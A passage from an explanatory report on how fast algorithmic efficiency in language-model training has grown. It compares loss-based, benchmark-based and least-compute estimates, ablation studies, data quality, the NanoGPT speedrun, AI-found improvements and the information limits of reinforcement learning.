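The constants a and b measure how fast better methods reduce each term. Dividing them by the scaling exponents converts them into growth of effective parameters and effective data, which gives the time in which the compute needed for a fixed loss halves:

halving time = ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the formula gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95 percent interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3- to 1.8-fold a year. They tried about 90 versions, and pooling the ten best left the central estimate almost unchanged but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. With updated data, Epoch AI now gives an interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

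The interval is wide partly because developers adopted better methods and larger compute budgets at the same time. Few models combine old methods with a large budget, so the fit can't easily separate their effects. The trend implies that methods improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison within the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

The formula also assumes that the multiplier depends only on the date, as if all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Anson Ho, who led the study, has since called this assumption "clearly false". He cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

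Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, relax this assumption. They use 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, leave out reasoning models, and measure capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their formula has separate terms for the period and the developer:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

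A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. At the same compute, the log-odds are 0.69 higher in the last period, centred on late 2024, than in the first, centred on early 2023. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. The two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.4-fold a year.

That is close to the 2024 estimate, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because all the gain came between the first and middle periods. Among ten major developers alone, the shared gain over the whole span was only about 2.2-fold and was not statistically significant.

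Differences between models were much larger. At a given date, small developers would have needed 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same performance, and 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this gap arises because some models specialise in the kind of question used in the benchmark. Still, the difference in efficiency between two models from the same company can be far larger than the gain from 20 months of shared progress, so a trend fitted to a few models depends heavily on which ones are included.

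### Using a combined capability score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the efficiency multiplier grows by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

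The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share their data and methods. This is a sensible way to separate the effect of compute from other progress, but only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year, close to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Subtracting the effect of growing compute leaves about 0.30 a year for better methods, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

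A small error in k changes the estimate a lot because k enters the calculation twice. If k is lower, compute explains less of the rise in capability, which leaves more for efficiency, and each point of capability is worth more compute. The estimate is 4-fold a year with Llama 2's k of 0.20 and 20-fold with Llama 3.1's 0.12. Including statistical error, the range is 1- to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result because they could not explain why it was so different, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

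Measured progress also depends on the subject tested. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models usually reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, with errors below 2 percent, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. An index with many maths questions will therefore show faster progress in efficiency than one with few.

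### The least compute for each score

The highest well-known estimate comes from a method that needs no scaling law. The researcher picks a capability score, then lists the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model on the list. The slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of those compute amounts over time gives the rate at which the requirement falls.

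*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, December 2025) applies this to models from 2023 to 2025. It takes compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The twelve lines give annual rates from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold. The 60-fold in the title is a weighted geometric mean, with weights chosen by judgement.

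The median is a better summary than the weighted mean because a single score accounts for much of the difference between them. The 30,000-fold rate is for an index score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Without Grok 3, the rate for that score is still about 3,000-fold. Leaving out the score reduces the weighted mean from 57-fold to about 25-fold, while the median stays at 16-fold.

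The method can give absurd results when two companies reach the same level at nearly the same time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. The two companies used different methods, but AI methods in general did not improve that much in a month.

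Errors in the compute estimates also push the result upward. A model whose compute is underestimated may set a false record, while one whose compute is overestimated usually has no effect. An early version of MIRI's analysis gave rates such as 200-fold because of a few outliers whose compute estimates appeared to be wrong.

Comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba avoids most of these problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with one 11th of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 46-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it replaced some training compute with inference compute. It produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Their base models performed about equally, which still indicates a large reduction in training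 compute.

MIRI's overall estimate, after considering other evidence, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2- to 200-fold.

### Estimates by judgement

People with access to more information have mostly given lower numbers. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei cited 1.68-fold a year from a 2020 paper by his team, said that progress had probably sped up significantly since, and guessed "maybe ~4x/year" without giving an interval. The 1.68 figure is apparently Hernandez and Brown's result for image recognition, since a doubling every 16 months is 1.68-fold a year.

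Amodei sees the private data of a leading company, so his guess deserves more weight than most. But his figure may count some hardware gains twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also objects that 4-fold a year for seven years would be a 16,000-fold gain, far more than its author can attribute to known improvements. This objection is weaker if Amodei meant only the current rate, as some readers suggested.

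Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a guess of about 4.5-fold a year for performance on useful tasks and treats much higher estimates as plausible. Eli's *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* combines several sources to estimate 6.3-fold. In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of about 10-fold a year including post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2- to 50-fold. He said this was a personal view that might change from day to day. He is confident only that the rate is several-fold a year, because the results of different methods are all consistent with that.

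More recent publications mostly reuse older measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study, which matches the original interval from Ho and colleagues. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the newer estimate of 6-fold but puts the growth of effective compute at a conservative 10-fold a year. It attributes 1.5-fold to better hardware and 2.5-fold to higher spending, which leaves only 2.7-fold for efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still relies on four earlier estimates. Two are the trends for language models and image recognition, and a third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), puts the efficiency gain in running finished models at about 3-fold a year. The fourth, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, is only about 9 percent a year because it excludes every improvement whose benefit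 depends on scale.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates based on loss miss much of the gain from RL, better-chosen training data and the software around a model. Redwood Research guesses that efficiency measured by loss alone has recently grown less than 3-fold a year. The slow fall in the losses of OpenAI's models before February 2026 is consistent with this guess.

Benchmarks can also overstate the improvement. Developers train for the tests in current use, and an index from 2025 includes tasks, such as operating other software, that almost nobody trained models for in 2023. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from a change in what developers train for. That change may be valuable, but it doesn't mean that a model needs less compute to learn everything else.

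The largest difference is between catching up and advancing the frontier. MIRI measured how quickly other developers can reproduce a capability after someone has demonstrated it. Calculating effective compute requires knowing how much more compute the old methods would have needed to reach a capability that is new today.

Mertens and colleagues' data can support anything from Amodei's guess to MIRI's headline figure, depending on the question. They estimate shared progress at about 3.4-fold a year. But in a little over two years, the least compute with which any major developer reached 15 percent on MMLU-Pro (after adjusting for guessing) fell 50-fold, or roughly 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or roughly 60-fold a year.

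A developer that is catching up knows that the goal is attainable and can often learn how others reached it. It can also distil a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. This looks like a 30-fold improvement in efficiency if BERT's own training compute isn't counted. The leading developer can't get the same saving on its most capable model, because no stronger model exists to distil. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate for this reason, but developers often don't reveal whether they used distillation.

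Missing compute figures for closed models affect every method that uses recent data. For example, MIRI had to leave out OpenAI's o1, which might have reached some scores earlier than Grok 3 and with less compute. Leaving it out could make the later fall in required compute look steeper than it was.

The problem affects Mertens and colleagues' conclusion that higher compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro rose by 2.5, and they attribute 2.9 to compute, more than the entire gain. However, they use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, ten times Epoch AI's figure. With Epoch's figure and the same slope, compute would account for only about 2.1 of the 2.5. They repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute mattered most, so that general result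 does not depend on GPT-4.5, although compute's exact share does.

### Dividing progress between compute and efficiency

Effective compute is a product, so its growth can be divided between the two factors by taking logarithms. Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute at 5-fold a year. If efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and

share from compute = ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59 percent

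The other estimates give quite different shares:

| Efficiency growth per year | Basis | Growth of effective compute | Share from compute | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Losses of published models, 2012–2023 | 15× | 59% | 41% |
| 4× | Amodei's guess, 2025 | 20× | 54% | 46% |
| 6× | Combined capability score | 30× | 47% | 53% |
| 10× | Anson Ho's guess, including post-training | 50× | 41% | 59% |
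| 16× | Least compute for each score, median | 80× | 37% | 63% |
| 60× | Least compute for each score, weighted mean | 300× | 28% | 72% |

Compute grows 5-fold a year, so efficiency is the larger factor only if it grows faster than that. Nearly every estimate of efficiency growth has an interval that includes 5-fold, so the evidence does not settle which factor is larger. Anson Ho's interval of 2- to 50-fold, for instance, is consistent with compute accounting for anywhere from 29 to 70 percent of progress.

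The last two rows deserve less weight because they combine the growth of the largest training runs with the rate at which other developers reproduce old results using small ones. For the frontier, a range of about 3- to 10-fold is easier to defend. The lower end fits pretraining measured by loss, and the upper end allows for post-training and better data.

Compute's share was larger in earlier studies. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, which makes compute's share 80 percent. For 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues combined a million-fold increase in compute with their estimated 22,000-fold gain from better methods, which makes it 58 percent. They also calculated how much each factor reduced the models' prediction error, averaging over the orders in which the factors could be added. By that measure,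 compute contributed 60 to 95 percent of the reduction.

Efficiency's share of the growth in effective compute also depends on which models' compute one counts. Redwood Research expected training compute to grow only 3.5-fold a year. Combined with its estimate of 4.5-fold for efficiency, that makes efficiency's share 55 percent. The share is larger still for a company whose best model did not use the most compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about three times as much training compute as GPT-4 had 29 months earlier, an increase of only 1.6-fold a year. Even if efficiency grew just 3-fold a year over that time, it would account for about 70 percent of the growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

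## Where the efficiency gains come from

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, came out in December 2024, almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency grew tenfold a year between them, as in Anson Ho's best guess, DeepSeek's methods were about a million times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, finds this hard to reconcile with the two models. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with newer kinds of attention, but it is still a transformer, and the differences don't look large enough to explain a factor of a million. When researchers test such changes one by one, each saves a modest amount of compute. Unless the estimates are too high, the rest of the gain must come from how the changes behave at larger scale or from better training data.

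### Architecture

Each expert layer in a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A developer can therefore add parameters without adding much computation per token. Microsoft's 2026 model uses about one in 29 of its parameters for any given token. The experts a token skips do nothing to help predict the next token, so the model isn't 29 times as efficient as a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

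In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reviewed published comparisons and estimated that the mixture-of-experts design cuts training compute by at most a factor of 2. Their review stops at 2023, and developers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts, so the saving may now be larger.

Many changes to attention save memory instead of arithmetic. While a transformer generates text, it keeps a record of every earlier token for each of its attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. With long texts, these records fill the chip's memory, and the arithmetic units sit idle. In multi-query attention, from 2019, all the heads share one record, so a model with 64 heads needs 1/64 of the memory for these records but predicts somewhat worse. Later versions recover most of the lost accuracy, either by sharing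 each record among a few heads or, as DeepSeek does, by storing a compressed record.

These changes make long inputs practical but barely affect a count of training FLOP. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks they are probably very important but can't put a number on them.

### Optimizers and schedules

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam and its variant AdamW also adjust each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW to train a small transformer to the same loss.

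Muon, an optimizer from 2024, works on whole matrices of parameters. An ordinary update tends to change a matrix strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Muon makes these changes roughly equal in size, so the model also learns from the weaker directions. In *modded nanogpt remixed*, a set of controlled comparisons, the same tuned transformer took 10 minutes 15 seconds to train with Adam and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, which is about 1.7 times faster. The developers of two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon.

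Gundlach and colleagues also compared three common schedules for raising and then lowering the learning rate during a training run. The differences in compute were under 5 percent.

### Removing one method at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments to find out which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version, trying several learning rates for each. They then compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved.

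| Newer component | What it does | Saving over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Sets the size of each update | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Gives the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms numbers between matrix multiplications | 1.17× |

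These savings overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with older versions of four components (normalisation, position encoding, the activation function and the learning-rate schedule). Multiplying the gains from each component predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. The same method predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, and the measured figure was 7.9.

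They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping only the engine would then exaggerate how much engines have improved. The 1.33 figure is also uncertain, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.

Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better datasets and better tokenizers brings the total efficiency gain at this small scale to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the historical estimate.

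### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest. The remaining loss scaled as compute to the power of −0.093 for the modern transformer, −0.089 for the retro transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The newer components moved the curve without changing its slope much, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers made it steeper.

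A steeper curve can look like steady invention. Suppose the reducible loss falls as compute to the power of 0.10 with an old method and 0.15 with a new one, and the two are equally good at today's budget, which we can call 1. To match the new method at a budget of C, the old one needs C^1.5. Developers switch to the new method now, never improve it, and use four times as much compute every year:

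| Year | Compute used | Compute the old method would need | Apparent efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 512 | 8 |

Efficiency doubles every year when measured against the old method, even though nobody has invented anything since year 0. It doesn't rise when measured against the new method. The doubling would stop if the budget stopped growing.

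Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows exponentially. The models appear to become about 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as a dense transformer.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Switching to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and moving from the Kaplan split of parameters and data to DeepMind's contributes a factor of 3.7. The gains from these two changes depend on scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the total gain in logarithmic terms. All the other changes, including the estimate for mixtures of experts, contribute a combined factor of 2.6. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the one from Ho and colleagues,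 and better data and untested inventions could explain the difference.

This is a very long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times larger. A small error in the slope therefore becomes a huge error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to about 36,000. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the 3,360 figure is only a rough estimate. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

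If the result holds, developers with small budgets have gained much less from the past decade of research than the largest companies have. At 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold over ten years, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give.

Scale-dependence explains recent progress less well. Ho points out that models improved a lot in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is a more likely cause.

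### Better training data

Selecting data saves compute by removing text that teaches the model little. Developers delete duplicates and badly extracted pages, and train classifiers to pick the documents most likely to improve the model.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that work on training data is important, and Ho now suspects that most efficiency gains come from data. Part of their evidence is that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, some of it written by models. They also note that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. This spending shows that companies value data highly, but not how much compute it saves. Ho is also unsure whether data can account for most of the gains, because studies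 that try to exclude distilled models and model-written data still find very fast progress.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of these, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they graded the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, cut it by a factor of 3.7.

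Multiplying these two savings gives about 44-fold, but Patel and Han's combined rate of 1.57-fold a year gives only about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate figures therefore overstates the total, as it did in the ablation experiments. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, but effects that add up in benchmark points need not multiply in compute.

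The balance may be different in large models. Careful selection of training text helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity, but a large model can absorb mediocre text, and with strict filtering it may run out of new text and have to repeat what is left. Patel and Han also think model research contributed mainly by making large training runs possible, keeping them stable and within memory limits. Experiments with small models can't measure that contribution.

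*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives data quality a smaller role. Andrej Karpathy trained a model on fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text and matched the largest GPT-2 model on a test of choosing how a passage continues. He says GPT-2 processed 100 billion tokens. However, OpenAI probably repeated a small dataset about ten times, so part of the saving came from having more new text, whatever its quality. Gundlach guesses that, with the amount of text held fixed, better quality saved a factor of 2 to 4.

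### Byrnes's sceptical breakdown

Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes 2- to 3-fold to mixtures of experts, less than 1.5-fold to five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2-fold to changes they left out. Multiplying the higher figures gives a 9-fold gain.

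He thinks engineering for particular hardware can also improve efficiency, perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, or 3-fold over one that already has the obvious improvements. But these gains can't continue exponentially, since nobody can use more than 100 percent of a chip or store a number in less than one bit.

For nanochat, Karpathy's cheap replacement for GPT-2, Byrnes guesses that better learning algorithms contributed 5-fold and better data 8-fold to the 40-fold saving not due to hardware or engineering. These guesses are close to Patel and Han's experimental results of 3.7-fold and 12.0-fold, respectively. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, so this agreement makes his breakdown more credible. But both comparisons are at about the scale of GPT-2. Grok 4 used 50 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs, and architecture could contribute much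 more at that scale.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The main event uses a model of 124 million parameters, eight H100 chips, a standard web dataset and a target loss of 3.28. Because the hardware and data stay the same, a faster time is nearly always a gain in efficiency. Gundlach estimates that almost all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and that better use of the chips contributed only a factor of 1.1.

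Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. METR (2026) used an AI coding assistant to classify each record by where its main idea came from. Ideas imported from existing papers or software accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0 and new inventions for 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

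Most of the 31-fold gain came from applying what researchers already knew. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had already fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025. Over the next 14 months it only roughly halved. Simple changes often helped as much as clever ones. Switching to a newly released attention library made training 30 percent faster, and upgrading PyTorch, the standard deep-learning software, made it 9 percent faster.

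METR warns against reading too much into the speedrun, which records only the ideas that worked and not how much effort went into failures. It also covers only pretraining, which is one part of AI research, and methods that help a tiny model may not help a large one. Keller Jordan, who started the speedrun, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale, though Muon did.

By April 2026, four records credited an AI system alongside a person. One system found that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but said they look much like recent human contributions. It also warned that the models' training data may have included relevant ideas, and that nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work.

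### The compute needed to find better methods

Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale don't work at large scale. Byrnes suggests that the error in the Kaplan scaling laws lasted two years partly because finding it took many large training runs. Companies therefore use a lot of compute on research before the final training run for a released model.

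In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the final runs' share of that spending for three companies. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from estimates of FLOP, chip utilisation and rental prices.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
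|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends on a rough estimate for a video model. Without that family of models, the share falls to about 12 percent. All these figures are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

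A company that can copy others should need fewer experiments and so put a larger share of its compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

Most estimates of efficiency ignore the compute used in research to find better methods. Suppose OpenAI spends $400 million on experiments and finds a method that halves the cost of a $500 million training run. The method saves $250 million on that run, so OpenAI recovers the cost of the experiments only if it uses the method again. Companies do reuse good methods, often in larger runs where they save more.

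Leaving out research compute doesn't distort estimates of efficiency growth as long as research compute grows in proportion to the compute used in final training runs. If it grows faster, some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from using more compute. This may have happened with GPT-5, whose final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's while OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still growing.

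### Improvements found by AI systems

AI systems have already found efficiency improvements that companies use. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important calculation in Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut the model's training time by 1 percent. Since then, researchers have tested how much AI agents can find on their own and at what cost.

METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors to the speedrun and estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to make training 1 percent faster. It then had AI agents try to improve on the record from March 2026. Older models such as GPT-5 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but agents did better than a person with the same budget only up to about $3,000. The comparison favours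 people because METR's human figure covers only labour, while experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs.

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the company Prime Intellect had Claude and OpenAI's Codex work for two weeks on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun in which they could change only the optimizer and related settings. The score was the number of training steps needed to reach the target. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. Both agents were good at tuning settings and combining published methods, but neither could improve on the baseline when Prime Intellect allowed only new ideas.

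Newer models do much better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models by how much of the gap to the human record they closed. GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent, and Claude Fable 5, the best, closed 82 percent, with 2,726 steps. These scores imply that the human record had fallen to about 2,600 steps, so the human contributors, who may have used AI themselves, had also made a lot of progress.

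Wang (2026) reported in June that an automated research system from the start-up Recursive had cut the main event's record by 3 percent, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) had an agent monitor a training run and rewrite the optimizer's code during the run. On image and language tasks without a tuned recipe, this matched or beat the best standard recipe. The method could help researchers with unusual problems more than the leading companies, which already tune their recipes carefully.

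These results had not clearly sped up public progress by August 2026. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running measures of efficiency, including the speedrun, a similar contest in image recognition, a chess engine and software for solving optimization problems. None showed a clear acceleration, although reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply over the same period. METR finds the lack of acceleration puzzling, since in January a simple AI method had improved on the best known results for five optimization problems.

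Companies may be keeping their best discoveries private. Anthropic also limits how much Fable 5 helps develop frontier language models, so outside tests could underestimate what Anthropic's staff can do with AI.

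## Whether reinforcement learning changes the rate

Reinforcement learning (RL) gets far less information out of each FLOP than pretraining does, but since late 2024 it seems to have raised capability a great deal while using a small share of training compute. Researchers disagree about how it did this, and about whether developers can expect a similar return now that RL uses much of the training compute.

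### One step of RL

Microsoft AI has described how it used reinforcement learning to train MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model it built on its 2026 base model. In one step, the model gets a maths problem with a known answer and writes 16 attempts, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer. A program checks the answers and drops the problem if fewer than 5 percent or more than 80 percent are right. Otherwise the model writes another 112 attempts, for a total of 128. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, apart from adjustments for length and for stray words in other languages.

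The program then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 32 of the 128 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes tokens in the correct attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong ones slightly less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Limiting how far any token's probability may shift helps keep training stable.

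Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update rewards a pointless detour in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem. This error averages out only over many attempts, because pointless detours also appear in wrong solutions, where they are penalized.

Reinforcement learning takes about a third more arithmetic per token than pretraining. The model uses 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token and another 6 to learn from it, compared with 6 in pretraining. Discarded attempts add more computation. But the two kinds of training differ mainly in how much the model learns from each token.

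### At most one bit per attempt

In pretraining, the model learns from its prediction error on every token. The corrected DeepMind formula gives a loss of 1.97 nats, or 2.8 bits, per token for a model trained with roughly Chinchilla's compute, so a 10,000-token document contains about 28,000 bits of surprise. Most of that is noise that no model could predict, but the reducible part still comes to about 2,250 bits.

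An RL attempt of the same length ends in a single verdict, right or wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This is never more than 1, and it shrinks toward zero when success is very rare or nearly certain:

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts all end the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |
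| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 50% | 1.00 | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 85% |

The last column matters because when every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, the rewards have no spread. Each advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the compute used on that group. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better results by leaving such groups out of the update and by no longer training on problems that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time.

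Very hard problems are a bigger obstacle than easy ones because they are what a developer most wants the model to learn. Suppose MAI-Thinking-1 solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. The first 16 attempts usually all fail, and the program drops the problem. Even when one succeeds, Microsoft AI trains on the problem only if at least 10 percent of the full group of 128 attempts succeed, which almost never happens. The model can learn from the problem only after training on other problems has made it better at this one. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a way around this. The developer first trains the model on worked solutions to the problems it can't solve, then switches to RL once it can sometimes solve them.

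In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that the move from pretraining to RL cut the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The range is wide because the reduction depends on the length of the model's attempts at each task. While DeepSeek was training its reasoning model R1, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, so the model generated about 18 times as much text for each reward.

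Developers can give feedback more often. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) explains that a reward for the final result takes little compute but gives a weak signal. Rules that reward progress along the way give more frequent feedback. A second model can also grade each step of the reasoning, but running it takes additional compute.

Some bits of information are also more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from web pages is names, dates and turns of phrase, while a reward concerns exactly the result the developer wants. So although the information argument explains why RL should be slow at teaching a model large amounts of new material, a small amount of relevant information could still produce a large gain.

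### How performance grows with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of time on Nvidia's GB200 chips to look for an RL counterpart to the scaling laws of pretraining. They trained mainly on a set of 53,000 maths problems, keeping back 1,000 for testing, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of test answers that were correct:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

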